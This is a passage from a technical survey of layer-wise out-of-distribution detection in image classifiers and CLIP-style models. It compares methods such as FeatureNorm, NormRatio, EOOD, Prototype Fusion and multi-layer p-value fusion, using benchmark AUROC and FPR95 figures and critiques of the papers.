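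The Mahalanobis combination measures how far the energies lie from their usual values in either direction, so there is no need to choose a sign. Without an oracle, it beat the logits by 2.5 to 4.8 points on SVHN, Textures and MNIST, but it scored only 64% to 67% on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and Places365. Unusual activity across the layers seems to help detect images that differ in texture and colour, but it is a weak signal for new objects and scenes.

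Even the oracle's choice of hidden layer doesn't always beat the logits. Guglielmo and Masana repeated the comparison with ResNets, EfficientNet-B7 (another convolutional network) and ViT-B on four ID datasets. The best hidden layer beat the logits in 10 of the 12 far OOD comparisons but in only 6 of the 12 near ones. For ViT-B trained on CIFAR-10, even the best hidden layer scored 79.4% on near OOD data, against 90.9% for the logits.

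Adding layers can also hurt outside image classification. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) tested a correction for extreme activations on two medical datasets, applying it either at the penultimate layer alone or at all layers. Every detector did better with the penultimate layer alone on one dataset, while many did better with all layers on the other. The penultimate layer alone was better on average.

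### Corrupted images and training for hidden layers

Hidden layers had their largest advantage on covariate shift. When Guglielmo and Masana used corrupted CIFAR-10 test images as the OOD data, the best hidden layer beat the logits on all 19 types of corruption. For example, AUROC rose from 84.4% to 99.7% for Gaussian noise, from 71.3% to 96.7% for fog and from 56.5% to 83.0% for brightness changes. The first layers did well here, as expected, because a corruption changes the pixels but not the object. These figures have the same oracle and sign problems.

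Guglielmo and Masana also tried to make hidden layers reliable by training them for detection. Their method, R-EBO, adds a penalty at every convolutional layer when the energy of an ID image is above −25 or that of an outlier (an ImageNet image) is below −7. This fixes in advance the sign of the energy difference between ID images and outliers.

| ID data | Logits, ordinary training | Best hidden layer, ordinary training | R-EBO |
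| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, far OOD AUROC | 84.9% | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100, far OOD AUROC | 67.9% | 87.0% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10, classification accuracy | 82.3% | 82.3% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100, classification accuracy | 54.8% | 54.8% | 50.1% |

R-EBO lowered accuracy by more than four points on each dataset. It also had a large advantage over the other two columns because it was trained on real outliers. The comparison lacks a network trained with the same outliers and a penalty on the logits alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the hidden layers. The training also didn't help with every corruption. Compared with the ordinary logits, AUROC rose to 99.2% for Gaussian noise but fell from 89.8% to 76.0% for Gaussian blur.

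### Class prototypes at the last three stages

Gul and colleagues avoided both the sign problem and the scale problem by using cosine similarity, which always lies between −1 and 1. Their detector, Prototype Fusion, averages the feature maps at each of the last three stages of a network and rescales the result to length one. The prototype of a class is the rescaled mean of these vectors over its training images. If $m_\ell(x)$ is the similarity between a new image and the closest prototype at stage $\ell$, the OOD score is

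$$1 - \frac{\sum_\ell w_\ell\, m_\ell(x)}{\sum_\ell w_\ell}.$$

Equal weights worked better than weights that favoured the shallow, middle or deep stage. Gul and colleagues compared these weightings on OOD results, but someone without OOD data would also choose equal weights. Between 5% and 10% of the training images were enough to build good prototypes.

The table compares this detector's AUROC with those of the softmax baseline and ESOOD, a later detector related to LA-OOD that can stop before the last layer. The CIFAR rows use a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet rows use a ResNet-50.

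| ID data | OOD data | Softmax baseline | ESOOD | Prototype Fusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.8% | 84.6% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.6% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 79.8% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 72.9% | 90.2% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 74.8% | 68.9% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | 84.7% | 79.8% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet | SUN (scenes) | 79.3% | 83.5% | 80.7% |
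| ImageNet | Places (scenes) | 77.5% | 75.7% | 77.7% |

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Prototype Fusion gained more than 20 points on textures and on house numbers, but almost nothing on scenes. It was slightly worse than the baseline when CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 served as each other's OOD data, and much worse (67.6% against 75.7%) when a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on CIFAR-10 images. ESOOD, which also uses several depths, is an exception on near OOD data. It had a clear lead on the same pair of datasets with ResNet-18 (79.8%), but not when CIFAR-10 was the ID data.

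The advantage of using three stages instead of only the last one is an average over mostly far OOD datasets, so it doesn't show this split.

### Combining layers as statistical tests

A detector can also make layers comparable by turning each layer's score into a p-value, the share of held-out ID images that score as low as the new image or lower. If 30 of 1,000 held-out ID images look at least as unfamiliar as the new image at some layer, the p-value there is 0.03. Across ID images, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every layer, whatever the layer's width or type of score.

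Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, treat detection as a test at each of $m$ layers. To keep the false alarms of the separate tests from adding up, they borrowed several corrections from statistics, including these three:

- **Fisher's method** computes $-2\sum_\ell \ln p_\ell$ and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. With four layers the limit is 15.5.
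- **The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure** sorts the p-values and flags the image if the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05\,k/m$ for some $k$.
- **The Cauchy combination** averages $\tan\big((0.5-p_\ell)\pi\big)$ and flags the image if the average exceeds 6.3. Very small p-values dominate it.

*p-DkNN* (2022) used a fourth rule, twice the average p-value, which is valid no matter how strongly the layers depend on each other. The table shows the results of all four rules for hypothetical images, using p-values from four layers.

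| p-values at the four layers | Fisher | Benjamini–Hochberg | Cauchy | Twice the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | accept | flag | flag | accept |
| 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | flag | accept | accept | accept |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | flag | flag | flag | flag |

Fisher's method works best when every layer gives weak evidence, while Benjamini–Hochberg and Cauchy work best when one layer gives strong evidence. Fisher's method also assumes that the layers' p-values are independent, but each layer computes its output from the one before. If all four layers give the same p-value, Fisher's method flags every image with $p < e^{-15.5/8} \approx 0.144$, so it rejects 14% of ID images instead of 5%. Doubling the average p-value protects against this but misses images that stand out at only one layer.

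One can avoid the problem by treating the combined number as one more score and calibrating it on fresh ID images. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) computes a p-value for every channel, combines these into one p-value per layer, and combines those into a final p-value that it calibrates on separate validation data.

Li and colleagues scored each layer of a ResNet-18 by the distance to the 50th-nearest training image. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, combining the layers' scores with Fisher's method lowered the average FPR95 from 24.1% with the last layer to 7.5%. With CIFAR-100, it fell from 67.8% to 34.8%. AUROC for CIFAR-10 rose much less, from 95.8% to 96.9%. They measured FPR95 at an ID acceptance rate of "approximately" 95%, so if Fisher's method rejected more than 5% of ID images, its reported FPR95 would be too low. The OOD test sets were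 house numbers, textures, LSUN crops, shrunken LSUN and iSUN, with no near OOD set.

The gains were smaller in a network with a classifier at each of five depths, trained on CIFAR-100. The AUROC of the energy score was 77.7% at the first classifier, peaked at 85.3% at the fourth and was 84.5% at the last. Fisher's method reached 87.2%.

*Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) applies the approach to a specialized language model. It randomly switches off units (dropout) in several layers, computes one p-value per layer from the results, and combines these p-values with averaging rules chosen to keep the false-alarm rate below a set limit.

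### The path from layer to layer

The methods so far treat an image's scores at different layers as separate pieces of evidence. But the scores could be ordinary at every layer and still change from layer to layer in an unusual way. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) treats the scores across layers as a single curve and looks for curves that differ from those of the training data.

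De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, worked with the features themselves. For each class, they computed the mean features at every layer, which they call the class route. They subtracted the route of the predicted class from an image's features to get a residual $r_\ell$ at each layer. A small network, trained only on ID images, predicts each residual from the one before, and the image's surprise is

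$$D(x) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{d} \frac{\big(r_{\ell+1,d}-\hat r_{\ell+1,d}\big)^2}{\hat\sigma_{\ell,d}^2},$$

where $d$ runs over the features and $\hat\sigma^2_{\ell,d}$ is the usual squared error on ID images. As a check, they paired an image's residual at one layer with another image's residual at the next. Prediction got worse in all 16 tests, so the path does carry information about the individual image.

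They removed the part of this surprise that an ordinary score from the final features could already predict, then added the rest to that score with a fixed weight of 0.3. They used no OOD data for tuning. They tested this on all 152 combinations of 38 networks and four ID datasets. The table gives average FPR95 without and with the surprise.

| Score it was added to | Near OOD | Far OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
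| Mahalanobis++ (final features) | 42.9% → 40.8% | 24.8% → 19.2% |
| nearest neighbours (final features) | 51.9% → 46.6% | 29.2% → 18.5% |
| X-Mahalanobis (several layers) | 46.2% → 45.5% | 22.4% → 18.6% |

The gain was larger on far OOD data than on near OOD data for every score, although far OOD data left less room for improvement. De la Jara and colleagues suggest that a near OOD image often resembles a training class so closely that the network processes it like a member of that class. X-Mahalanobis, which already uses several layers, gained almost nothing on near OOD data. The surprise helped least on the hardest near OOD sets for ImageNet.

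## Choosing a block in a convolutional network without examples of unfamiliar inputs

An oracle layer is chosen using the OOD test images, which a detector builder doesn't have before deployment. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, instead made pseudo-OOD images by cutting training images into pieces and shuffling the pieces. They then chose the block that responded much more strongly to the original images than to the shuffled ones. The method needs no retraining and leaves the network's classifications unchanged.

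### FeatureNorm and NormRatio

FeatureNorm measures how strongly a block responds to an image. If $z_i$ is the feature map of channel $i$, with $M$ channels in all, Yu and colleagues compute

$$a_i = \sqrt{\sum_{w,h} \max\big(z_i(w,h),\,0\big)^2}, \qquad f(x;B) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i ,$$

where $w$ and $h$ run over the positions in the map. The maximum removes negative values, which they treat as inactive filters. For example, a channel with the values 3, −2, 0 and 4 has a norm of $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. If the block's only other channel has a norm of 1, the FeatureNorm is 3.

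The detector treats an image with a high FeatureNorm as familiar, on the reasoning that training tunes the filters to patterns in the ID images. It needs only this number and a threshold that 95% of ID images reach, with no class means, covariance matrix or labels.

NormRatio then chooses the block:

1. Cut each training image $x_i$ into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the nine pieces to get a jigsaw image $\hat{x}_i$.
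2. Compute the FeatureNorm of both images at every block $B_n$.
3. Divide the original's value by the jigsaw's and average the result over all $I$ images:

$$R_n = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\frac{f(x_i;B_n)}{f(\hat{x}_i;B_n)} .$$

4. Keep the block with the largest $R_n$.

NormRatio doesn't account for how much FeatureNorm varies between images. Suppose shuffling lowers the norm by a third at one block, for a ratio of 1.5, but the norms of ordinary images there range from 1 to 10. Most shuffled images then have norms in the ordinary range. At another block, ordinary images might all score about 1.1 and shuffled ones about 1.0, with almost no variation. That block separates the two groups perfectly with a ratio of only 1.1. An AUROC between original and shuffled images would measure the separation directly. However, in the networks where Yu and colleagues compared NormRatio with detection performance,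 the block with the largest NormRatio was also the best at detecting real OOD images.

### The selected blocks and the expected tunnels

Each residual block counted as one block in ResNets and MobileNetV3 (a compact convolutional network), and each convolutional layer counted as one block in VGGs. WideResNet-28 is a 28-layer ResNet with ten times the usual number of channels.

| Network | Training data | Selected block | Position |
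| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | first of two in the last stage | last but one |
| WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-10 | third of four in the last stage | last but one |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | "layer 7" | last but two |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | second of three in the last stage | last but one |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | thirteenth convolutional layer | last |
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | block 17 | last |

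The method selected the same block in all five trials of each CIFAR-10 network. The label for VGG-11 is puzzling because the seventh of its eight convolutional layers is the second to last, while the reported position and the 4 × 4 feature maps both match the sixth layer of the standard design.

The selections agree only partly with the tunnel hypothesis. Tunnels tend to be long after training on a few classes of small images and short after training on varied data, and the ImageNet networks generally used later blocks. But the CIFAR-10 selections don't line up with the start of the tunnel. In the experiments of Masarczyk and colleagues, the extractor of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 took up 13 layers, which puts the selected block just inside the tunnel. Under the stricter 99% rule, ordinary ResNets had no tunnel, so the same block would belong to the extractor. In VGG-16 and VGG-19, the tunnel started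 at layer 7. If it also started there in VGG-11, the sixth layer would be the last one before the tunnel.

The comparison can't show that tunnels determine the best block. Yu and colleagues did not train linear probes, so it is unknown where the tunnels in these networks began, if they had any. Training data, resolution and architecture also change together between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rows. NormRatio picks the block where shuffling weakens the response most, which may not be the block where features stop helping to classify new classes. Even without a tunnel, NormRatio would make the same choices in ResNets if the last block responded too strongly to every input.

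### Where FeatureNorm works and where it fails

The table gives AUROC for the CIFAR-10 networks, with the energy score of the logits for comparison.

| OOD data | ResNet-18: energy | ResNet-18: FeatureNorm | WideResNet-28: energy | WideResNet-28: FeatureNorm | VGG-11: energy | VGG-11: FeatureNorm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 94.1% | 98.7% | 90.5% | 99.2% | 92.3% | 98.2% |
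| Textures | 90.4% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 97.1% | 92.1% | 95.1% |
| LSUN, cropped | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| LSUN, shrunken | 95.9% | 95.3% | 94.9% | 98.3% | 89.6% | 83.1% |
| iSUN | 95.3% | 95.4% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 89.0% | 86.1% |
| Places365 | 90.3% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 85.2% |
| **Average** | 94.1% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 97.3% | 91.7% | 91.2% |

FeatureNorm was better on house numbers, textures and LSUN crops in all three networks. On Places365, it was five to six points worse in ResNet-18 and VGG-11. In WideResNet-28 it had the higher AUROC but also the higher FPR95 (48.7% against 39.1%), so at the usual threshold it accepted more of the scenes as familiar.

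The norms at each depth help explain this pattern. House numbers produced low norms at every block except the last. Shrunken LSUN images produced higher norms than CIFAR-10 images in shallow blocks and lower norms in deeper ones. Like Wang and colleagues, Yu and colleagues attribute this to image complexity, though noise from resizing probably contributes. A useful block must therefore be deep enough that edges alone don't activate it, but in these networks it must also come before the last block. Places365 scenes are about as complex as CIFAR-10 images, so they differ mainly in content.

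On ImageNet with VGG-16, FeatureNorm's AUROC averaged 94.1% over one dataset of plants, two of scenes and one of textures, compared with 88.1% for the energy score. With MobileNetV3 it averaged 90.3%, against 89.3% for ODIN, the strongest competitor. With ResNet-50 it averaged 91.6%, below the 93.0% of ReAct, which clips unusually large penultimate activations before computing the energy. FeatureNorm fell behind mostly on scenes, scoring 85.0% on Places to ReAct's 91.6%, but it did better on Textures, with 95.4% to 89.8%.

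None of these tests used standard near-OOD sets, such as CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 network or NINCO for an ImageNet network. *Mahalanobis++* reports that the final features of natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, tend to have larger norms than those of ImageNet images. A detector that uses a large norm as a sign of familiarity would then rank many of these OOD images as more familiar than ImageNet images.

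### Why the last block responds strongly to unfamiliar images

Training rewards large norms in the last block. The logit of class $i$ is the product of the feature vector $f$ and the class weights $W_i$, which one can write as

$$v_i = \lVert f\rVert\,\lVert W_i\rVert \cos\theta_i ,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. Lengthening $f$ increases all the differences between logits. With two classes and a logit difference of 2, the softmax probability of the favoured class is 88%. Doubling the length of $f$ raises it to 98%. Once the network classifies a training image correctly, it can therefore lower its loss by making the features longer.

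This pressure applies only to training images, so it doesn't by itself explain why unfamiliar images also get features with large norms. Yu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using the mean and variance of the training data. Each block in an ordinary ResNet applies a convolution, then batch normalization, and adds the result to its input. Unfamiliar images can have large values after the rescaling, and the addition increases the norm further. WideResNet-28 puts the convolution after the normalization and the ReLU, so the last step before the addition is a convolution whose filters respond weakly to unfamiliar patterns.

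Changing the order of operations in ResNet-18 raised AUROC from 84.6% to 90.8% on Places365, from 95.3% to 97.0% on shrunken LSUN and from 95.4% to 97.4% on iSUN. On Textures it fell slightly, from 92.3% to 91.9%. The order of operations matters, but it can't be the only cause of the last block's overconfidence. WideResNet-28 already uses the better order and VGG-11 has no skip connections, yet both had an overconfident last block.

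The direction of the last block's features still carries useful information. When Yu and colleagues kept three existing scores but replaced the last block's norm with that of the selected block, all three improved in all three CIFAR-10 networks. The energy score's average FPR95 fell from 29.7% to 17.6% in ResNet-18 and from 46.5% to 35.4% in VGG-11, beating FeatureNorm alone (25.7% and 39.3%). In WideResNet-28, FeatureNorm alone remained the best, with an FPR95 of 13.5% against 24.0% for the energy score with the replaced norm.

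### Choosing a block by conditional entropy

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *EOOD*, used the same 3 × 3 jigsaws but measured how much information a block discards. If $\mathcal{B}^{(l)}$ is the output of block $l$, their score is the conditional entropy of the block's input given its output:

$$f^{CE}(x,l) = H\big(\mathcal{B}^{(l-1)} \mid \mathcal{B}^{(l)}\big) = H\big(\mathcal{B}^{(l-1)},\mathcal{B}^{(l)}\big) - H\big(\mathcal{B}^{(l)}\big).$$

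Entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. Suppose a block's input takes one of four equally likely values, and its output records only whether the value was in the upper or lower half. The input and output together have 2 bits of entropy, and the output alone has 1 bit. The difference, 1 bit, is the conditional entropy of the input given the output, which measures how much information about the input is missing from the output. Real activations are continuous, and Yang and colleagues estimate their entropy from the distances between nearest neighbours.

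The detector accepts an image when the conditional entropy is high, so at the chosen block it treats strong compression as a sign of familiarity. The entropy estimate may also partly measure activation strength, since the entropy of a continuous variable rises when its values are scaled up.

To select the block, they compare each training image $x_i$ with its jigsaw $\hat{x}_i$ and compute the conditional entropy ratio

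$$R^{(l)} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\frac{\big|f^{CE}(x_i,l)-f^{CE}(\hat{x}_i,l)\big|}{\max_j \big|f^{CE}(x_j,l)-f^{CE}(\hat{x}_j,l)\big|} .$$

The method chooses the block with the largest ratio. Because the ratio is divided by the maximum difference, it measures how even the differences are, not how large. If four images have differences of 1, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 1. If they have differences of 10, 10, 10 and 100, it is 0.325, although every difference is larger. Taking absolute values also hides the direction of the differences, so a block gets the maximum ratio even if shuffling raises the entropy of half the images and lowers that of the rest by the same amount.

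Despite these weaknesses, the ratio picked the best block in both networks where Yang and colleagues checked it. In WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 it chose block 10 of 12, with a ratio of 0.33, and jigsaws of 2 × 2 and 4 × 4 pieces led to the same block. In WideResNet-50 on ImageNet it chose block 12 of 16, with a ratio of only 0.08. NormRatio had chosen block 11 in WideResNet-28 and block 15 of 16 in ResNet-50, which has the same block arrangement as WideResNet-50. The best block therefore depends on the score as well as the network.

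Yang and colleagues did not compare EOOD with FeatureNorm, but the two papers overlap enough to set their AUROCs side by side.

| Network and ID data | OOD data | Softmax baseline | FeatureNorm | EOOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.9% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunken | 93.7% | 98.3% | 95.1% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.0% | 98.2% | 95.1% |
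| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunken | 86.3% | 83.1% | 94.9% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 85.7% | 86.1% | 95.8% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | SUN | 78.3% | 94.4% | 83.2% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Places | 77.6% | 90.2% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Textures | 81.7% | 95.1% | 86.5% |

FeatureNorm is the better detector in six of the eight rows, and by a wide margin on ImageNet. The ImageNet rows are the fairest comparison because both groups used the public PyTorch network. On CIFAR-10, the softmax figures in the two papers agree to two decimal places even though the groups trained WideResNet-28 for different lengths of time, so the later paper may have copied the baselines. The later paper's energy figures for VGG-16 on SUN, Places and Textures are identical to those Yu and colleagues reported for MobileNetV3, which suggests a copying error.

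EOOD's results also varied sharply between networks. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC on the set labelled LSUN was 98.4% with WideResNet-28 and 68.4% with VGG-16. Its near OOD set for the CIFAR networks was resized TinyImageNet, which simple image statistics can identify, so the scores of about 95% on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence of how well it detects new classes. Gul and colleagues point out that estimating entropy adds considerable computation. *Mysteries of the Deep* also uses entropy to guide the choice of layers in image-text models.

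### What shuffled images can stand in for

Both methods rely on shuffling to destroy the object, and so imitate a new class, while keeping colours and textures. But in a 224-pixel image, each piece of a 3 × 3 jigsaw is about 75 pixels wide, large enough to show a dog's head. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, showed such images to people and networks, using 16 broad categories such as airplane and knife. The table gives accuracy on shuffled images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

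| Viewer | 3 × 3 pieces | 6 × 6 pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% |
| ConvNeXt, second version | 94.9% | 64.7% |

Most 3 × 3 jigsaws still show a recognizable member of a training class, so they are closer to covariate shift than to semantic shift. They also seem less unfamiliar to networks trained with more modern methods. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose test photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, which favoured high accuracy. Even so, a 6 × 6 grid would imitate a new class better on ImageNet.

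Shuffling the same number of pieces hurts recognition more when the images are small. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), an ordinary network still classified 84.8% of shuffled Caltech-256 photographs correctly but only 66.7% of shuffled TinyImageNet images, counting only images it had classified correctly before shuffling. The paper attributes the gap mainly to resolution. A shuffled image is therefore probably a better stand-in for a new class on CIFAR-10, where a piece is about 10 pixels wide, than on ImageNet. According to *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025), shuffled images are almost trivial for some networks and very hard for others, including VGGs, so the same method of making pseudo-OOD images produces tests whose difficulty varies between networks.

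Jigsaws also represent only one kind of unfamiliar image. Yu and colleagues found that the norms of jigsaws change with depth like those of complex OOD images without a recognizable object. Jigsaws have as much texture as the original images, plus new edges at the seams, so they can't imitate the plain backgrounds of house numbers. A block chosen using jigsaws can still work for house numbers, as the CIFAR-10 results show, but the method doesn't guarantee it. Sometimes no single block suits every input. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the final layer was best for NINCO and for ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes), while earlier layers were better for Textures and corrupted photographs.

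Other stand-ins have their own biases. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared Gaussian noise images, adversarially perturbed images and images of held-out classes, which they left out when training extra networks. They used the stand-ins to set the parameters of detectors at a fixed layer, not to choose a layer. Even with one parameter to set, the choice of stand-in could matter a great deal. For a nearest-neighbour detector on an ImageNet ResNet-50, AUROC on iNaturalist was 63.8% after tuning on noise, 86.4% on adversarial images and 86.0% on held-out classes. On CIFAR-10, the same detector gave nearly the same results with all three.

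Held-out classes resemble semantic shift more closely than jigsaws do, but they require much more computation. Mondal and colleagues built 50 different splits of the CIFAR-10 classes and trained a network for each. Choosing a block this way also assumes that the best block stays the same when the held-out classes return to the training set. Stand-ins that take less computation can suffice when the setting being chosen doesn't depend much on the kind of OOD data. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that tuning a logit-based detector on synthetic samples made from ID data gave nearly the same setting as tuning it on real OOD datasets. Fixing that setting at 20% of the number of classes gave consistently good results, whereas the best layer depends on the kind of image.

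### Whether the best block moves with depth

Yu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks are better at detecting complex OOD images because they have more blocks that respond to content instead of edges. AUROC on shrunken LSUN images did rise with depth, from 83.1% in VGG-11 to 95.3% in ResNet-18 and 98.3% in WideResNet-28. But these networks also differ in width, skip connections and the order of operations. Changing only the order of operations in ResNet-18 closed more than half of its gap to WideResNet-28.

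No study seems to have varied only a network's depth and recorded the best detection layer each time. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) varied depth in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* They trained ResNets with 10 to 152 layers and a fixed base width on 500 ImageNet classes, then tested detection on the remaining ImageNet classes and on scenes from Places. Detection improved with depth, roughly in step with classification accuracy, and they saw no sign that extra depth hurt it. They did not compare layers within each network, so the best layer could have been earlier or later in the deeper networks.

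The layers that Abdelzad and colleagues chose can't fill the gap either, because the choice relied on OOD images. Besides layer 13 of the CIFAR-10 ResNet, they chose the second convolutional layer of a CIFAR-10 VGG-16. For CIFAR-100, they chose the first pooling layer of the VGG and the ninth residual layer of the ResNet. These are far earlier than most of the blocks that NormRatio selected, but they were chosen for a different score.

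## Pretrained networks: where the best layer lies and how it is picked

Using shuffled images to choose a block requires a network trained on the ID classes. Many detectors instead use a network that another group has trained on a far broader collection of images. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. A user can turn CLIP into a classifier for any list of classes by typing their names. A detector built on that classifier treats images of the listed classes as ID, and it is called zero-shot because it needs no further training.

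*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), the main layer-by-layer study of pretrained vision networks, covers seven kinds of network. It reports that the last layer is usually the best single layer, but that averaging the scores of several layers can still greatly improve detection in some networks.

### Maximum concept matching at every layer

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, whose outputs are vectors in one shared space. Training pulls the vector of an image towards the vector of its own caption. To build a classifier, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfinch", and encodes it as a vector $T_k$. The classifier then assigns an image with the vector $I(x)$ to the class whose prompt vector has the smallest angle to it. Maximum concept matching (MCM) turns the same comparison into a detection score:

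$$S(x) = \max_k \frac{\exp\big(\cos(I(x),T_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(I(x),T_j)/\tau\big)} .$$

This is the softmax baseline with text vectors in place of class weights. The temperature $\tau$ strongly affects the scale of the scores. For example, if there are 1,000 classes, and the best prompt has a cosine of 0.30 with the image while all the others have 0.15, the score is 0.9997 with $\tau = 0.01$. With $\tau = 1$, the value in most of the experiments, it is 0.00116, barely above the 0.001 that equal probabilities for all classes would give. A small range does no harm by itself, since detection depends only on the order of the scores.

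To compute the score at an earlier layer, the researchers had to map that layer's features into the space shared by images and text. CLIP's image encoder ends with a projection, a matrix that maps the last layer's features to vectors as long as the text vectors. Skip connections keep a transformer's features the same length at every depth, so the researchers could pass any layer's features through the final normalization and projection. In networks with an ordinary classifier, they likewise reused the classifier and took the largest softmax probability as the score. The stages of a ResNet differ in width, so they first pooled the feature maps to a common size and multiplied them by a random, untrained matrix.

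### Single layers and averages of layers

The seven kinds of network are three that learn from images paired with text (CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder), three that learn from images alone (DINOv2, MoCo v3 and MAE), and supervised ViTs. ImageNet was the ID dataset, and the OOD datasets were iNaturalist (plants), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures.

Most of the networks had their highest AUROC and lowest FPR95 at the last layer. The few exceptions, such as a lower FPR95 at layer 3 of DINOv2, were small and differed between architectures.

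The researchers then averaged the scores of several layers, always including the last one, and tried every combination of a given size. As the researchers added layers, FPR95 fell steadily in the smaller CLIP networks and moderately in MoCo v3 and MAE. SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 improved less reliably, and supervised ViTs hardly changed. In the largest CLIP network, ViT-L/14, and in Perception Encoder, combinations of many layers made detection worse. The best combinations usually had three to six layers.

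*Mysteries of the Deep* explains these differences with three measurements. The first, SVCCA, compares the activation patterns of two layers. Similarity fell quickly with the distance between layers in CLIP but slowly in supervised ViTs, so the supervised ViTs' layers were more redundant. The second is how often two layers chose the same class. The layers of CLIP's ViT-B networks agreed over wide ranges of depth, but those of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder agreed less. The third is each layer's confidence. The early layers of supervised ViTs gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes, so their scores contained little information, whereas confidence rose gradually through CLIP. On this account, averaging works when layers make different errors but broadly agree on the answer.

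The paper also has a proposition that averaging widens the expected gap between ID and OOD scores beyond the gap at any single layer. This cannot be true. The gap of an average is the average of the gaps, so it never exceeds the largest one. Averaging can help only by reducing the scatter around the gap. Suppose that two layers separate ID from OOD images by $g_1$ and $g_2$ standard deviations, and that their scores have equal scatter and a correlation of $\rho$. The average separates the two groups by

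$$\frac{g_1+g_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}$$

standard deviations. With two equally good layers, this beats either layer whenever $\rho$ is below 1. With $g_1 = 2$ and $g_2 = 1$, it gives 2.12 when the scores are uncorrelated but only 1.73 when $\rho = 0.5$, which is worse than the better layer alone. A layer half as good as the last one therefore improves the average only if the correlation is below 0.125.

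This calculation supports the emphasis on diversity and explains why a redundant, weaker layer can do harm. But the explanation came after the results and is based on a handful of networks. CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder all learn by matching images with text, yet only CLIP gained reliably, so the type of training doesn't predict the outcome.

### Picking layers by entropy

A builder without OOD images can't search for the best combination. The researchers therefore chose one from unlabelled ID images:

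1. List every combination of up to five layers that includes the last one. A 12-layer network has 562.
2. For each combination, average the layers' MCM scores for every ID image.
3. Sort the averaged scores into a histogram with $B$ bins. If $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$, compute the entropy $H = -\sum_b p_b \ln p_b$.
4. Keep the combination with the lowest entropy.

If four bins hold 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% of the images, the entropy is 0.80. If each bin holds 25%, it is 1.39, the maximum for four bins. Low entropy means that ID images have similar scores, so a threshold can be set close to most of them, leaving a smaller range of scores in which OOD images are accepted as ID.

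However, the rule does not depend on where the scores of the OOD images fall. A combination that gave every image the same score would have an entropy of zero, the best possible value, but would detect nothing. The rule can work only if the candidate combinations with a tight ID distribution also tend to separate ID from OOD images well. This was the case in CLIP's ViT-B/32, where the combinations formed two clusters, one with low entropy and low FPR95 and the other with high entropy and an FPR95 close to that of the last layer alone. The conference slides for *Mysteries of the Deep* describe the relation between entropy and FPR95 as linear.

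The table gives FPR95 for two CLIP networks, which differ in patch size (16 or 32 pixels).

| OOD data | ViT-B/16, last layer | ViT-B/16, chosen layers | ViT-B/32, last layer | ViT-B/32, chosen layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist | 30.67% | 15.98% | 33.85% | 12.02% |
| SUN | 37.41% | 45.58% | 40.99% | 28.98% |
| Places | 43.67% | 35.71% | 46.71% | 35.69% |
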